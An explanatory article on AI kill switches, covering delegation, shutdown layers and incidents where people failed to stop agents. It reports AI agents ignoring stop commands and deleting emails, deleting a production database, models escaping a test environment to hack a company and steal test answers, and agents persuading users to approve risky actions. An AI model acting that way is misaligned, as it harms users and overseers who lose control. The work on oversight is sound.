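# The AI kill switch: does shutting down a delegated system return the task to people?

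## What does it mean to hand a task to an AI system and take it back?

An AI kill switch is any means of stopping an artificial intelligence system immediately, whether by ending its computation, removing its access to other systems or cutting its power. The idea drew wide public attention in 2026, as organisations handed AI systems whole tasks that employees used to perform, such as paying suppliers or maintaining software. Taking a task back can involve stopping the system, reversing what it has already done and having people do the work again. A kill switch directly achieves only the first of these, although politicians and campaigners often present immediate shutdown as the guarantee that people can take tasks back.

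### Delegation, tools and advice

Delegating a task to an AI system means having the system carry it out without a person performing or approving each step. A clerk who pays supplier invoices and enters the amounts in a spreadsheet is using a tool. The program adds up the columns, the clerk does everything else, and the work stops when the clerk goes home. If the clerk asks a chatbot which invoices look suspicious and then pays the rest, the chatbot has given advice. The advice may be poor, and the clerk may follow it without much thought, but a person still makes each payment. When the task is delegated, the AI system reads the invoices, checks them against the orders and sends the money, and the clerk learns of the payments afterward, from a log or a supplier's complaint.

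*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for handing work to AI systems, describes a range of roles from tool through interactive assistant and collaborator to autonomous system with limited oversight. The same software can fill all of these roles. Whether a task has been delegated therefore depends on the arrangement between people and the system, and an organisation can gradually delegate a task without deciding to. A clerk who has to approve four hundred recommended payments before lunch is officially taking advice, but in practice has delegated the decision. Part of the reason, according to the paper, is that checking long chains of machine reasoning and switching between cases tires reviewers enough to make them unreliable at spotting errors.

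According to the same paper, delegating a task includes assigning authority and responsibility for it, which brings accountability for the outcome. Between people, these tend to go together. For example, a colleague who takes over the invoices gets the bank password and also the blame for paying one of them twice. An AI system can have the password but can't answer to the supplier, so responsibility stays with people, who may by then know little about how the invoices get paid. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without explicit rules, responsibility spreads until nobody can tell who is at fault.

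They also distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow job, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own. An open-ended task is harder to take back than a narrow job, whose next step is known, because the current plan may exist only in the system's records and whoever takes over would first have to reconstruct it.

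### What an AI agent can touch

Most of the tasks at issue go to AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, plan steps towards it and carry them out by operating other software or machines. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, similarly describes agent systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Typically, a language model, a program that generates text, runs inside a loop. The surrounding software turns the model's output into a command, such as a file edit or a bank transfer, executes it and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next output. Agents now work on their own for hours, according to NIST, and people use them to write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

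An agent can access roughly what its credentials allow. These are the passwords, access tokens and payment details that its users have supplied. With the credentials for a mailbox, it can write to customers in a company's name, and with those for a payment account, it can spend the company's money. It can also reach some physical systems. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who has sponsored a bill on AI kill switches, mentions control of transportation systems alongside financial transactions and cyber operations in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

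Agents can also pass work to other agents, or to people. Suppose a company gives a job to agent A, which gives part of it to agent B, which gives part of that to agent C. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A may have no agreement with C and no view of C's work, and that B may have commercial reasons for keeping its supplier hidden. The company may then not know which systems are acting on its behalf. The paper proposes that each agent pass on only the access the smaller job requires, and that one alarm cancel the access tokens along the whole chain. These are designs for a future network of agents, so an organisation cannot assume that its current agents work this way.

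### Where the kill switch comes from

The kill switch is much older than AI. Factory machines carry a large button or a pull cord that cuts the power or stops the motion. Engineers design it for the worst moment, so that a panicking operator or a passer-by with no training can find it and use it. They also accept that a sudden stop may damage the machine, because an injured worker is worse than a broken gearbox. (Engineering standards set detailed rules for how such a stop must behave.)

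An ordinary shutdown takes the parts of a machine out of service in order, leaves them undamaged and makes a restart easy. If an agent that pays invoices were shut down this way, it would complete or cancel its current payment, save its records and list the remaining work. A kill switch can stop the same agent between two steps, with seven payments sent and only five recorded.

A stop button works only if somebody notices the danger and can press it, so engineers also developed the dead man's switch, which lets a machine run only while a person keeps doing something, such as holding down a handle or pedal. If a train driver collapses and lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. The device has failed in ways its designers did not expect. In 2003, at Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver died of a heart attack at the controls and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Drivers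 on many trains must now also respond to a prompt at intervals. Nuclear power stations have their own emergency stop, the scram, which rapidly inserts control rods into the reactor core to halt the chain reaction.

Refineries and chemical plants automate the decision to shut down, using safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches*, written by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, presents these systems as forerunners of the AI version. It defines a kill switch as something that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. As the paper uses the term, an AI kill switch may stop a system entirely or only restrict some of its activities, and it may disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Commercial products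 already exist at the narrow end of that range. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

Specialists disagree about whether the word "switch" helps. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the factory version is one big switch, whereas the AI version is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". He suggests something like a dead man's switch, in which a chip in a data centre would run only while it kept receiving a message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, considers a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug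 a cable") and a worldwide one almost impossible. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects to the metaphor itself because it reduces a web of interconnected technologies to a single device. Nitzberg and Vermeer disagree less than they seem to, since the cable is easy to unplug only for someone who knows where the system is running and controls the building.

The factory comparison has another, less discussed weakness. An emergency stop protects people from a machine but isn't meant to give them its work, and nobody who halts an assembly line expects to finish the cars by hand. A lathe worker can also see the half-cut part in the machine, whereas an agent's half-finished work may be in other people's inboxes and bank accounts.

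### Revocation, undoing and resumption

"Reversing a delegation" can thus mean several things. *Revocation* is withdrawing the system's power to act. *Undoing* is reversing the effects of what the system has already done. *Resumption* is people performing the task again to an acceptable standard. Each can happen without the others, as some simple cases show:

- A company stops its purchasing agent at noon, and the forty payments that the agent sent that morning stand.
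- An editor throws out a draft that an agent wrote and restores the old text, while the agent carries on with the next chapter.
- An insurer stops the agent that assesses its claims, and nobody left on the staff knows how to assess one.

People can resume a task without revoking its delegation to the AI system. For example, staff may start answering customers themselves while an agent that nobody has disconnected keeps replying, so customers get two answers to every question.

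Revocation, undoing and resumption can succeed or fail separately because they depend on different things. Revocation depends on who controls the computers and the credentials. Undoing depends mostly on the kind of action the agent took. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is easy to reverse, while sending the email, deleting the database or executing a financial trade is not. They would therefore impose stricter limits on an agent's authority before it starts irreversible work. Resumption depends on whether there are people with the skill, time and records to do the job, which no kill switch can provide.

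Revocation still matters because an agent that is still running can repeat a mistake as fast as staff correct it, so they often have to stop it before they can repair anything. Where staff still do the task every week and the agent has only drafted documents, a shutdown may return the work to them within minutes. Shutdown alone is not enough when the agent's actions have had effects outside the organisation, or when the people who used to do the job have left or changed roles.

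A task can also be taken from an AI system without involving people. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, a contract can name a backup agent that receives the job automatically if the original agent misses a deadline. Similarly, Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require officials to consider a graduated set of measures that includes moving a dependent operation to a backup system or to an earlier version of the same technology. Either approach may be a sensible way to keep a service running, but a task that moves from one AI system to another has not returned to people, even if the first system was successfully switched off.

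### The claim, and why it became a public question in 2026

The claim to test is that immediate shutdown returns the task to human control, though its advocates seldom state it so directly. In the announcement of the bill from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI asks Congress to ensure that "humans remain the ones who can say stop". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is also a campaign group, hopes that people will have both hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. Saying stop and braking are both forms of revocation, but steering requires a person who can do the task. These supporters have catastrophes in mind, and a plain stop may be most of what anyone wants against a system that is attacking a power grid. The claim becomes doubtful when people extend it to the ordinary tasks that organisations delegate and still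 need done the next morning.

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the AI company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models abruptly for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), although neither model had escaped anyone's control. The directive arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and the models were off late that evening, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Customers could move their work to less powerful Anthropic models, which stayed available. Access returned only after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Talk of "human control" tends to merge two parties who had different roles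 in this episode. The provider, which supplies the AI system, switched it off, and the deployers, the organisations that use it for their own tasks, had no say.

The other event was closer to what most people imagine a kill switch is for. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the attack was meant to steal the answers to the test the models were taking, and it involved tens of thousands of automated actions. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran cited both episodes when they introduced their bill on 23 July.

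Hall recounts that in September the chief executive of Anthropic called for slower AI progress and one of his co-founders suggested mandatory kill switches. President Trump assured the public that we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner quotes. The British government rejected calls for a British kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. By October the trade press was covering the effects on organisations that deploy AI. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warned that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for when somebody else uses one.

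## Why is shutdown ranked as the strongest control over a process?

People who call for an AI kill switch usually assume that shutdown is the strongest control anyone can have over a running system, which makes sense if the aim is to keep the system from doing anything further. A clerk who can only watch an agent pay invoices has little control, one who approves each payment has more, and one who can switch the agent off seems to have the most. But this ranking is a poor measure of how well someone can direct the work, since switching off the agent doesn't get the invoices paid correctly.

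### What "process control" means

Process control over a delegated task is power over how the work proceeds, and whether it continues, while it is under way. For example, a manager might halt a payment run halfway through. Outcome control is power to accept, reject or correct the result afterwards, as when a manager finds a duplicate payment the next day and asks for the money back. Several other fields also use the term "process control", but stopping the process isn't the main form of control in any of them.

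In 1975, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished process control from decision control in legal disputes. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, gives their later definitions. Process control is control over developing and selecting the information on which a tribunal will decide, and decision control is the degree to which the parties can dictate the outcome. In an English or American trial, the parties gather and present the evidence and the judge or jury decides, so a defendant can have a lot of process control without any power to end the trial. In the inquisitorial courts of continental Europe, the tribunal controls both the evidence and the decision. Process control gives people a chance to influence the decision, which makes them more likely to consider the procedure fair.

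*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) distinguishes two things a manager can measure, behaviour and output. Managers of a tin-can plant understand the technology well enough to tell from watching the workers and machines that the cans will be good, without inspecting any. Nobody can write rules for being a good buyer at a fashion boutique, so the owner looks at sales, markdowns and stock turnover instead. The Apollo moon programme could have used either method, but because a single failure would have been so serious, hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. An agent with an open-ended task is often more like the boutique buyer. Its supervisor can read every step in the log without knowing whether the steps are good, which makes it hard to judge when to stop the agent.

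In industrial engineering, "process control" means keeping a physical process close to a target, such as a set temperature in a chemical reactor, by continually measuring and adjusting it. Control theory, the mathematics behind this, requires a known system and enough feedback from it (Manheim and Homewood, 2025, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*). An emergency shutdown of the reactor usually means that control in this sense has failed. The sense that matters for delegated AI tasks also applies to a running process, but it includes the power to end that process.

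### From watching to switching off

The table roughly ranks the powers a person can have over a running agent, from weakest to strongest. It follows the order that the case for kill switches implies and uses the clerk and the invoices as the example.

| Power | What the clerk can do | What the clerk still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Read the log of payments | Change any of them |
| Being alerted | Learn at once of an unusual payment | Act on the alert without some further power |
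| Approving steps | Allow or refuse each payment | Decide what the agent proposes |
| Adjusting | Tell the agent to spend less or avoid a supplier | Make sure that it complies |
| Overriding one output | Replace a wrong amount with the right one | Prevent the next wrong amount |
| Pausing | Hold the run while checking it | Get suppliers paid in the meantime |
| Taking over | Make the remaining payments personally | Match the agent's speed |
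| Shutting down | End the agent's activity | Get the remaining invoices paid by doing so |

Published scales of automation cover some of the same powers, but they mostly measure how much the machine does on its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The veto, in the middle of the scale, blocks one action but leaves the machine running. None of the ten levels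 is a shutdown, because the scale describes who decides and acts during normal operation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent could therefore rank high on the scale for reading invoices and low for paying them. Someone could then withdraw its power to pay invoices but let it keep reading them. A single ranking of controls that ends in total shutdown tends to obscure this useful option.

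A more recent scale seems to reverse this ranking, because the users with the least say have only shutdown, supposedly the strongest control. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant may have lost that power but can still pause the agent and ask for changes. An approver mostly signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. An observer can read the activity logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch that ends all of the agent's activity.

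The two rankings are compatible because they rank different things. Shutdown may be the most drastic single intervention, but a person who can do nothing else has very little control overall. A collaborator can presumably switch the agent off as well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents already in use, adopts the same five levels but records emergency stops separately, alongside approval requirements and monitoring. The European Commission's expert group on AI also avoided treating the switch as the highest form of human control in its 2020 self-assessment list. The list's question about whether an organisation has a "Stop" button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation is one of several on human oversight, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023).

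### The argument for putting shutdown at the top

The following argument is a reconstruction of the reasoning behind the ranking, not a quotation from any advocate of kill switches:

1. Control over a process is stronger the more of the process a person can change.
2. Control is stronger the less it needs the system's cooperation.
3. Shutdown ends the system's whole contribution and needs no cooperation from it.
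4. Once the system stops, the task is again a human one.

Premises 1 to 3 support ranking shutdown as the strongest control over a process. Premise 4 is needed to conclude that shutdown also guarantees people get the task back, so someone who wants only revocation doesn't need it.

The argument is appealing largely because shutdown doesn't require the agent's cooperation. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and an approval step works only if the agent asks for approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also ask how to prevent a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Cutting the power to the agent's computer doesn't require solving either problem.

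### Testing the premises

The premise that control grows with how much a person can change is ambiguous. A shutdown affects everything the agent would have done next, but the only change it offers is to stop the agent. Suppose the agent has forty payments left to make in a fixed order. A clerk who can only shut it down chooses how many go out, from none to all forty, which gives 41 possible results. A clerk who can approve or refuse each payment can produce any combination of them, which gives 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion. If payments 3, 17 and 30 are wrong, the second clerk can refuse those and let the other 37 through, while the first has to stop the agent after the second payment or let at least one wrong payment through.

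A clerk who approves every step can also stop the agent by refusing every request from some point on, but only if the agent always asks and respects the answer. Approval of every step is the stronger control by the measure in premise 1, while shutdown is stronger by the measure in premise 2. Which should rank higher depends on how far the clerk can trust the agent.

However, neither clerk can make the agent propose a better payment. Manheim and Homewood quote the economist Edward Herman's definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A kill switch gives its user the power to terminate action but not to initiate it. The warehouse foreman in Ouchi's article has wider power because he can ask a worker to stop one job and do a different one.

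Taking over likewise combines stopping the agent with choosing what happens next. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the user interfaces of 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes direct control of the task environment or of steps in the work. The paper describes takeover as going further, which would put it above shutdown on the ladder. But takeover needs more from the system. The clerk must be able to see which payments have gone out and get into the payment account, and an agent that has failed badly may have left no usable record.

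Other controls also work without the agent's cooperation. If the bank refuses any payment above €5,000, the limit holds whatever the agent does, and the electricity bill still gets paid. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a comparable policy for autonomous weapons, "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to a set area of operation. But someone has to foresee what such limits should rule out. A €5,000 limit would not stop a hundred fraudulent payments of €4,000. Shutdown doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular fault, which is a good reason to have a switch as well as limits.

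Whether a shutdown really ends the system's whole contribution depends on how engineers have built the switch. A stop button in an app may only send a request to the software that runs the agent, and that software must then act on it. Cutting the power or cancelling the agent's passwords relies less on the agent's own software, but each may leave something running elsewhere. The study by Feng, Kim and colleagues adds that an interruption works well only if the agent halts cleanly and the system deals sensibly with actions already in progress. It might abort them at once or finish the current step, and it might need a way to reverse recent ones. Premise 3 is thus a specification for a good kill switch, which an actual switch may or may not meet. (Whether an AI system would accept being shut down is a separate question.)

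Even a perfect switch needs a person to use it. Manheim and Homewood list shutdown procedures as a form of human control that requires attention, training and the ability to recognise that control has been lost. They name alert fatigue, boredom and slow detection among the ways human control fails. The operator may also depend on the agent's own logs for signs of trouble, in which case the agent's cooperation still matters for knowing when to stop it, even though the switch works without it.

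The premise that shutdown returns a task to people assumes that they will resume it, which depends on people and organisations, not on the switch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* contains similar wording in a question about whether platforms for building agents allow shutdown mechanisms that "delegate control back to the user". A user can receive control in this sense without knowing how to do the job. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a safeguard for a self-driving car may assume that a passenger can take over when rain blinds the sensors, but that assumption fails once people use the same car to transport children with nobody inside who can drive.

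### A veto held in reserve

A defender of the ranking can reply that most of a switch's value comes before anyone uses it. A manager who can dismiss an employee rarely needs to, because both know about the power and behave accordingly. Similarly, the possibility of shutdown may strengthen every weaker control. If an agent pays an invoice that the clerk has refused, the clerk can switch it off. If a provider offers no way to pause its agent, a customer who can stop using it immediately is in a good position to demand one.

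Ouchi's account of bureaucracies gives this reply some support. He argues that an organisation can't write a rule for every situation, but it can write a fairly small set that covers 90% of events and let superiors decide the remaining 10%. Employees accept that a superior may, within limits, specify their duties as the need arises. This authority makes an incomplete set of rules workable, even though managers use it only occasionally. The comparison with a kill switch is imperfect because Ouchi's superiors handle unforeseen cases by giving new instructions, whereas someone who has just a switch can only end the work.

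The threat of shutdown also has to influence somebody. Employees know they can lose their jobs, but a simple program that pays invoices won't be more careful just because it can be shut down. The threat must work mainly through the people who build, sell and run the system, and it is strongest when they lose something if the system stops.

The threat of shutdown must also be credible. A company whose staff can pay the invoices by hand can switch its agent off over a minor fault with little disruption. If nobody else can do the job, switching it off means late payments and angry suppliers, so the company will probably tolerate a lot of bad behaviour first, and its provider knows this. The value of holding a veto in reserve therefore depends partly on whether people can resume the task. The defender can explain why a switch is useful to a company that has kept that ability, but premise 4 still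 lacks support.

### What a person who can only stop the system controls

Manheim and Homewood warn that laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during a system's operation, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or through policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to avoid them. By these definitions, shutting down an agent is control, while a monthly audit of its payments and a supplier's right to appeal against a rejected invoice are oversight. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs some form of control behind it, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent harm unless someone can act on it.

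The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line whose products a human inspector accepts or rejects. If the line counts as the whole system, the inspector oversees it from outside and corrects its results. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is part of its control. They accept either description as long as the organisation states clearly how supervision works and what it is for. They also say that some systems act too fast, or are too poorly understood, for a person to intervene in time. A shutdown switch would be of little practical use to the operator of such a system.

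Philosophers have also asked what makes human control meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments wanted people to remain in control of lethal force but did not agree on what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did.

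Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It was right about its usual pictures but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that approves genuine invoices because they come from familiar email addresses has the same defect, which becomes apparent when a fraudster takes over one of those addresses.

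On this account, a person who can only stop the system has causal control over it but very limited rational control, the kind that lets behaviour follow reasons. The person can use the switch to express only one judgement, that the agent should not continue. If the clerk has good reason to pay a struggling supplier before a large one, the switch cannot convey that reason. Control on this account also requires more than being present and able to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use another paper's example of inadequate control, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", in which the operator has too little information or too few options. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise says that requiring an operator in the chain is too loose a standard, because operators often have little time and an incomplete picture,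 and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

However, the account doesn't require the person on duty to steer the system. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and Calvert describes meaningful human control as possible even when people are not in operational control. An agent that reliably follows a company's payment policy could therefore meet the tracking condition even if its supervisor has only an off-switch. Control would then come mostly from the policy and the design. The switch still matters because a system that kept running when its operators had good reason to stop it would fail to track that reason.

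Tracing requires that responsibility for an outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the idea with a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when the accident happens but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. They argue that pilots should similarly check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their job, and that designers must make this check possible.

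The same reasoning applies to the holder of a kill switch. If an operator never had the information or time to use the switch, whoever set up the arrangement is mainly responsible for a disaster. A manager might also let the last employee who knows how to pay the invoices leave. If the agent is later switched off and suppliers go unpaid, the manager still bears blame, even though nobody left at the company knew how to pay them.

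## What has to be switched off before a delegated AI system stops?

An AI agent that does office work is usually spread across several programs and computers. A model in one company's data centre generates its decisions, a program on another company's server carries them out, and a bank or mail service accepts the results because the agent has valid credentials. Stopping the agent for certain means stopping every part that could still act, and different people control different parts. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall interviewed, describes a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

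### The layers of a running agent

| Layer | Who holds the switch | What it stops, from narrowest to broadest | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model computation | The provider, or a deployer that runs its own copy | One request, or the model for every customer | The agent's program, which may call another model |
| Agent program | The deployer, or a vendor that hosts it | One agent | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and anything else with a valid credential |
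| Other agents it has started | Whoever runs each of them | One sub-agent, or the whole group | The main agent, which may start replacements |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | The administrator of the scheduler, or the service that holds the queue | One job, or every job on the scheduler | Work that has already begun |
| Access credentials | The bank, mail service or other issuer, and the deployer's administrators | One agent's access, or that of everyone who shares the credential | All the computing, and any action that needs a different credential |
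| Network connection | The deployer's network staff, or an internet carrier | One address, or a whole site | Computing inside the site, and copies elsewhere |
| Data centre | Its operator | One chip, or every customer in the building | Copies in other data centres |
| Electrical power | The utility or grid operator | One site, or everything on the same line | Any site with its own power supply |

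Switches nearer the bottom of the table generally depend less on the agent's software, but they tend to stop more unrelated work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several controls that would act directly on data centres, including kill switches in the chips and limits on the connections between them. Such a control could work whatever program the chip was running, so using it to stop an invoice agent might also stop a hospital's transcription service on the same hardware.

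Unlike most ways of stopping an agent, cancelling its credential doesn't stop any computing. The agent can go on planning payments, but the bank refuses them. Cancellation affects only that agent if it has its own credential, but can disrupt the whole finance department if everyone shares one password.

Feldgoise and colleagues use a similar scheme of "intervention levels", ranging from hardware and buildings to software and communications. At each level they identify "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner need not have developed the technology or even own it. At most levels, the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator, for example, can temporarily block a single internet address or disconnect many.

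The best level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking the criminal's internet address or access to the model may be enough. An agent that has escaped a contained environment without its deployer noticing may require several broader interventions at once, so several owners would have to act together. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would have to find out where the incident originates, the least disruptive way to end it, who controls that action and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the action had worked. A company with one misbehaving agent faces much the same questions.

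### Stopping one office agent

Suppose a company's invoice agent runs on the company's own server and uses a provider's model. It has started two sub-agents. One runs on the same server and matches invoices to orders. The other runs on a software vendor's computers and emails suppliers about discrepancies. A scheduled job starts a payment run at two every morning. The agent also has a payment credential, a token that lets any program presenting it send money from the company's account. At four in the afternoon, a clerk notices that the agent has been paying one supplier twice.

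The clerk types "stop" into the chat window. Unless the software treats that word as a command, the model processes it like any other text, and may not receive it until the current step ends. Another payment goes out, so the clerk calls an administrator, who ends the agent's main program.

The loop that connected the model to the company's systems is now gone, and the chat window goes dead. Most people would conclude that the agent was off. But several things can still happen:

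- The matching sub-agent keeps working if the main agent started it as an independent program.
- The vendor's sub-agent keeps writing to suppliers, because it already has its instructions.
- Payments that the agent has placed in the bank's queue go out that evening.
- At two in the morning, the scheduler starts a fresh copy of the main program, which finds the remaining invoices and begins to pay them.

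Ending the main program stopped only the part that the clerk could see. The administrator must also end the sub-agent on the server and ask the vendor to end the other sub-agent, which may be difficult if the vendor's support desk is closed. The administrator then cancels the scheduled job and any others the agent has created for itself. The bank has to hold the queued payments. Finally, the administrator cancels the payment credential so that an undiscovered copy of the agent can't use it to send money.

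While money is leaving the account, it would be better to cancel the credential first. That works against every copy of the agent at once, even if the administrator doesn't know where they are running. However, if the payroll software uses the same credential, salaries stop as well. Cancelling it also doesn't stop the emails to suppliers, which depend on mailbox access, and may not recall payments already in the bank's queue.

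The administrator still has to confirm that the agent has stopped. At six in the evening, a stopped agent looks just like one waiting for its next scheduled job, so someone should watch the account, the mailbox and the server until after two in the morning. The procedure also relies on a list of the agent's sub-agents, jobs and credentials. If nobody kept one, the administrator has to compile it while the agent is running, perhaps from the agent's own records.

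### What happened when people tried to stop agents

Real incidents have gone wrong in similar ways. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 reported failures in the interaction between people and AI agents. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and checked the remaining 950 candidates against the news reports behind them. They excluded cases that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm or did not arise from an interaction with people.

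The researchers then developed 12 types of failure from the incidents, and each incident could belong to more than one. They also recorded how independently the system was working. In 453 incidents, a person took part at each step, and in the other 242, the agent took the lead between the points where a person was involved. To test the categories, two of the researchers separately classified 139 incidents. Their agreement on the types of failure, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

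In 42 of the incidents, someone recognised a problem and tried to stop the system or transfer the work to a person, but did not regain control. In 60, people could see the problem but had no real opportunity to prevent its effects. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of those 60. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token that the company had obtained to manage internet domains but that also permitted the deletion.

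The best-known failure to stop an agent involved Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had told an agent not to act without her approval, according to Fortune (2026), but it began deleting her emails in bulk. Repeated stop commands from her phone had no effect. She had to go to her computer to end the program, which by then had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, Wang and colleagues report. In an older and less serious case, an Amazon Alexa speaker in Germany began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was out. The owner couldn't stop it from his phone, and it stopped only when the police entered the apartment and unplugged it.

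Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the agent, for instance through a second device or an administrator. The researchers say this is partly because the agent weighs a typed instruction against its other instructions. Ending the agent's program or unplugging the machine doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

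This finding is a good reason to put a switch outside the chat window, but it can't show how often the ordinary stop button fails. Wang and colleagues support it with three cases and don't count how many of the 695 incidents ended this way. Their databases also consist of publicly reported failures, so they usually leave out cases where someone pressed "stop" and the agent stopped.

The incidents also show why the less visible layers matter. In one, an attacker got into a trading agent's control panel and induced the agent to transfer funds. Nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. In another, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it could still reach stored copies.

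### When a provider or cloud company holds the switch

If an agent depends on a provider's model, the provider and the deployer can each interrupt it, but neither can stop all of it. The provider can refuse the agent's requests to the model, but it doesn't normally control the deployer's scheduler or bank credentials. The deployer can shut down its own programs and cancel its own credentials, but it can't shut down the model, which continues to serve other customers. If the agent runs on rented servers, the cloud company can also suspend the deployer's whole account, which may cut staff off from the records they need to work without the agent.

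A provider's switch can cut off many people who have nothing to do with the reason for using it. In June 2026, every customer lost access to two Anthropic models because of the US directive about foreign nationals, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed. A deployer's other layers would have kept running that night. Its scheduled jobs would still have started, and each would have failed unless the deployer's programmers had arranged for it to switch to another model.

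A foreign deployer may also have to worry about the provider's government. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) considers European alarm about the June shutoff overblown. Reiners thinks Washington was reacting hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. But Reiners also reports that the European Union asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models and did not receive even informal ones.

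One response is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs such a model on its own computers controls the switch at nearly every layer, and no provider can turn its agent off remotely. For the same reason, the developer can't stop a downloaded copy that is causing harm.

A deployer also can't count on the provider to react in time. In September, OpenAI told members of Congress that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about severe misalignment, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). The company said it was working toward fully autonomous shutdown. Allowing 30 minutes may be a sensible precaution against shutting down a widely used model over a false alarm, but it doesn't help a company whose database disappears in nine seconds. That company needs limits on its own credentials.

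### Cutting the electricity

People who doubt that software switches will work often fall back on pulling the plug. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examine whether US authorities could do this to a system that had escaped its operators' control. They treat it as the last of six increasingly drastic responses, each of which can fail:

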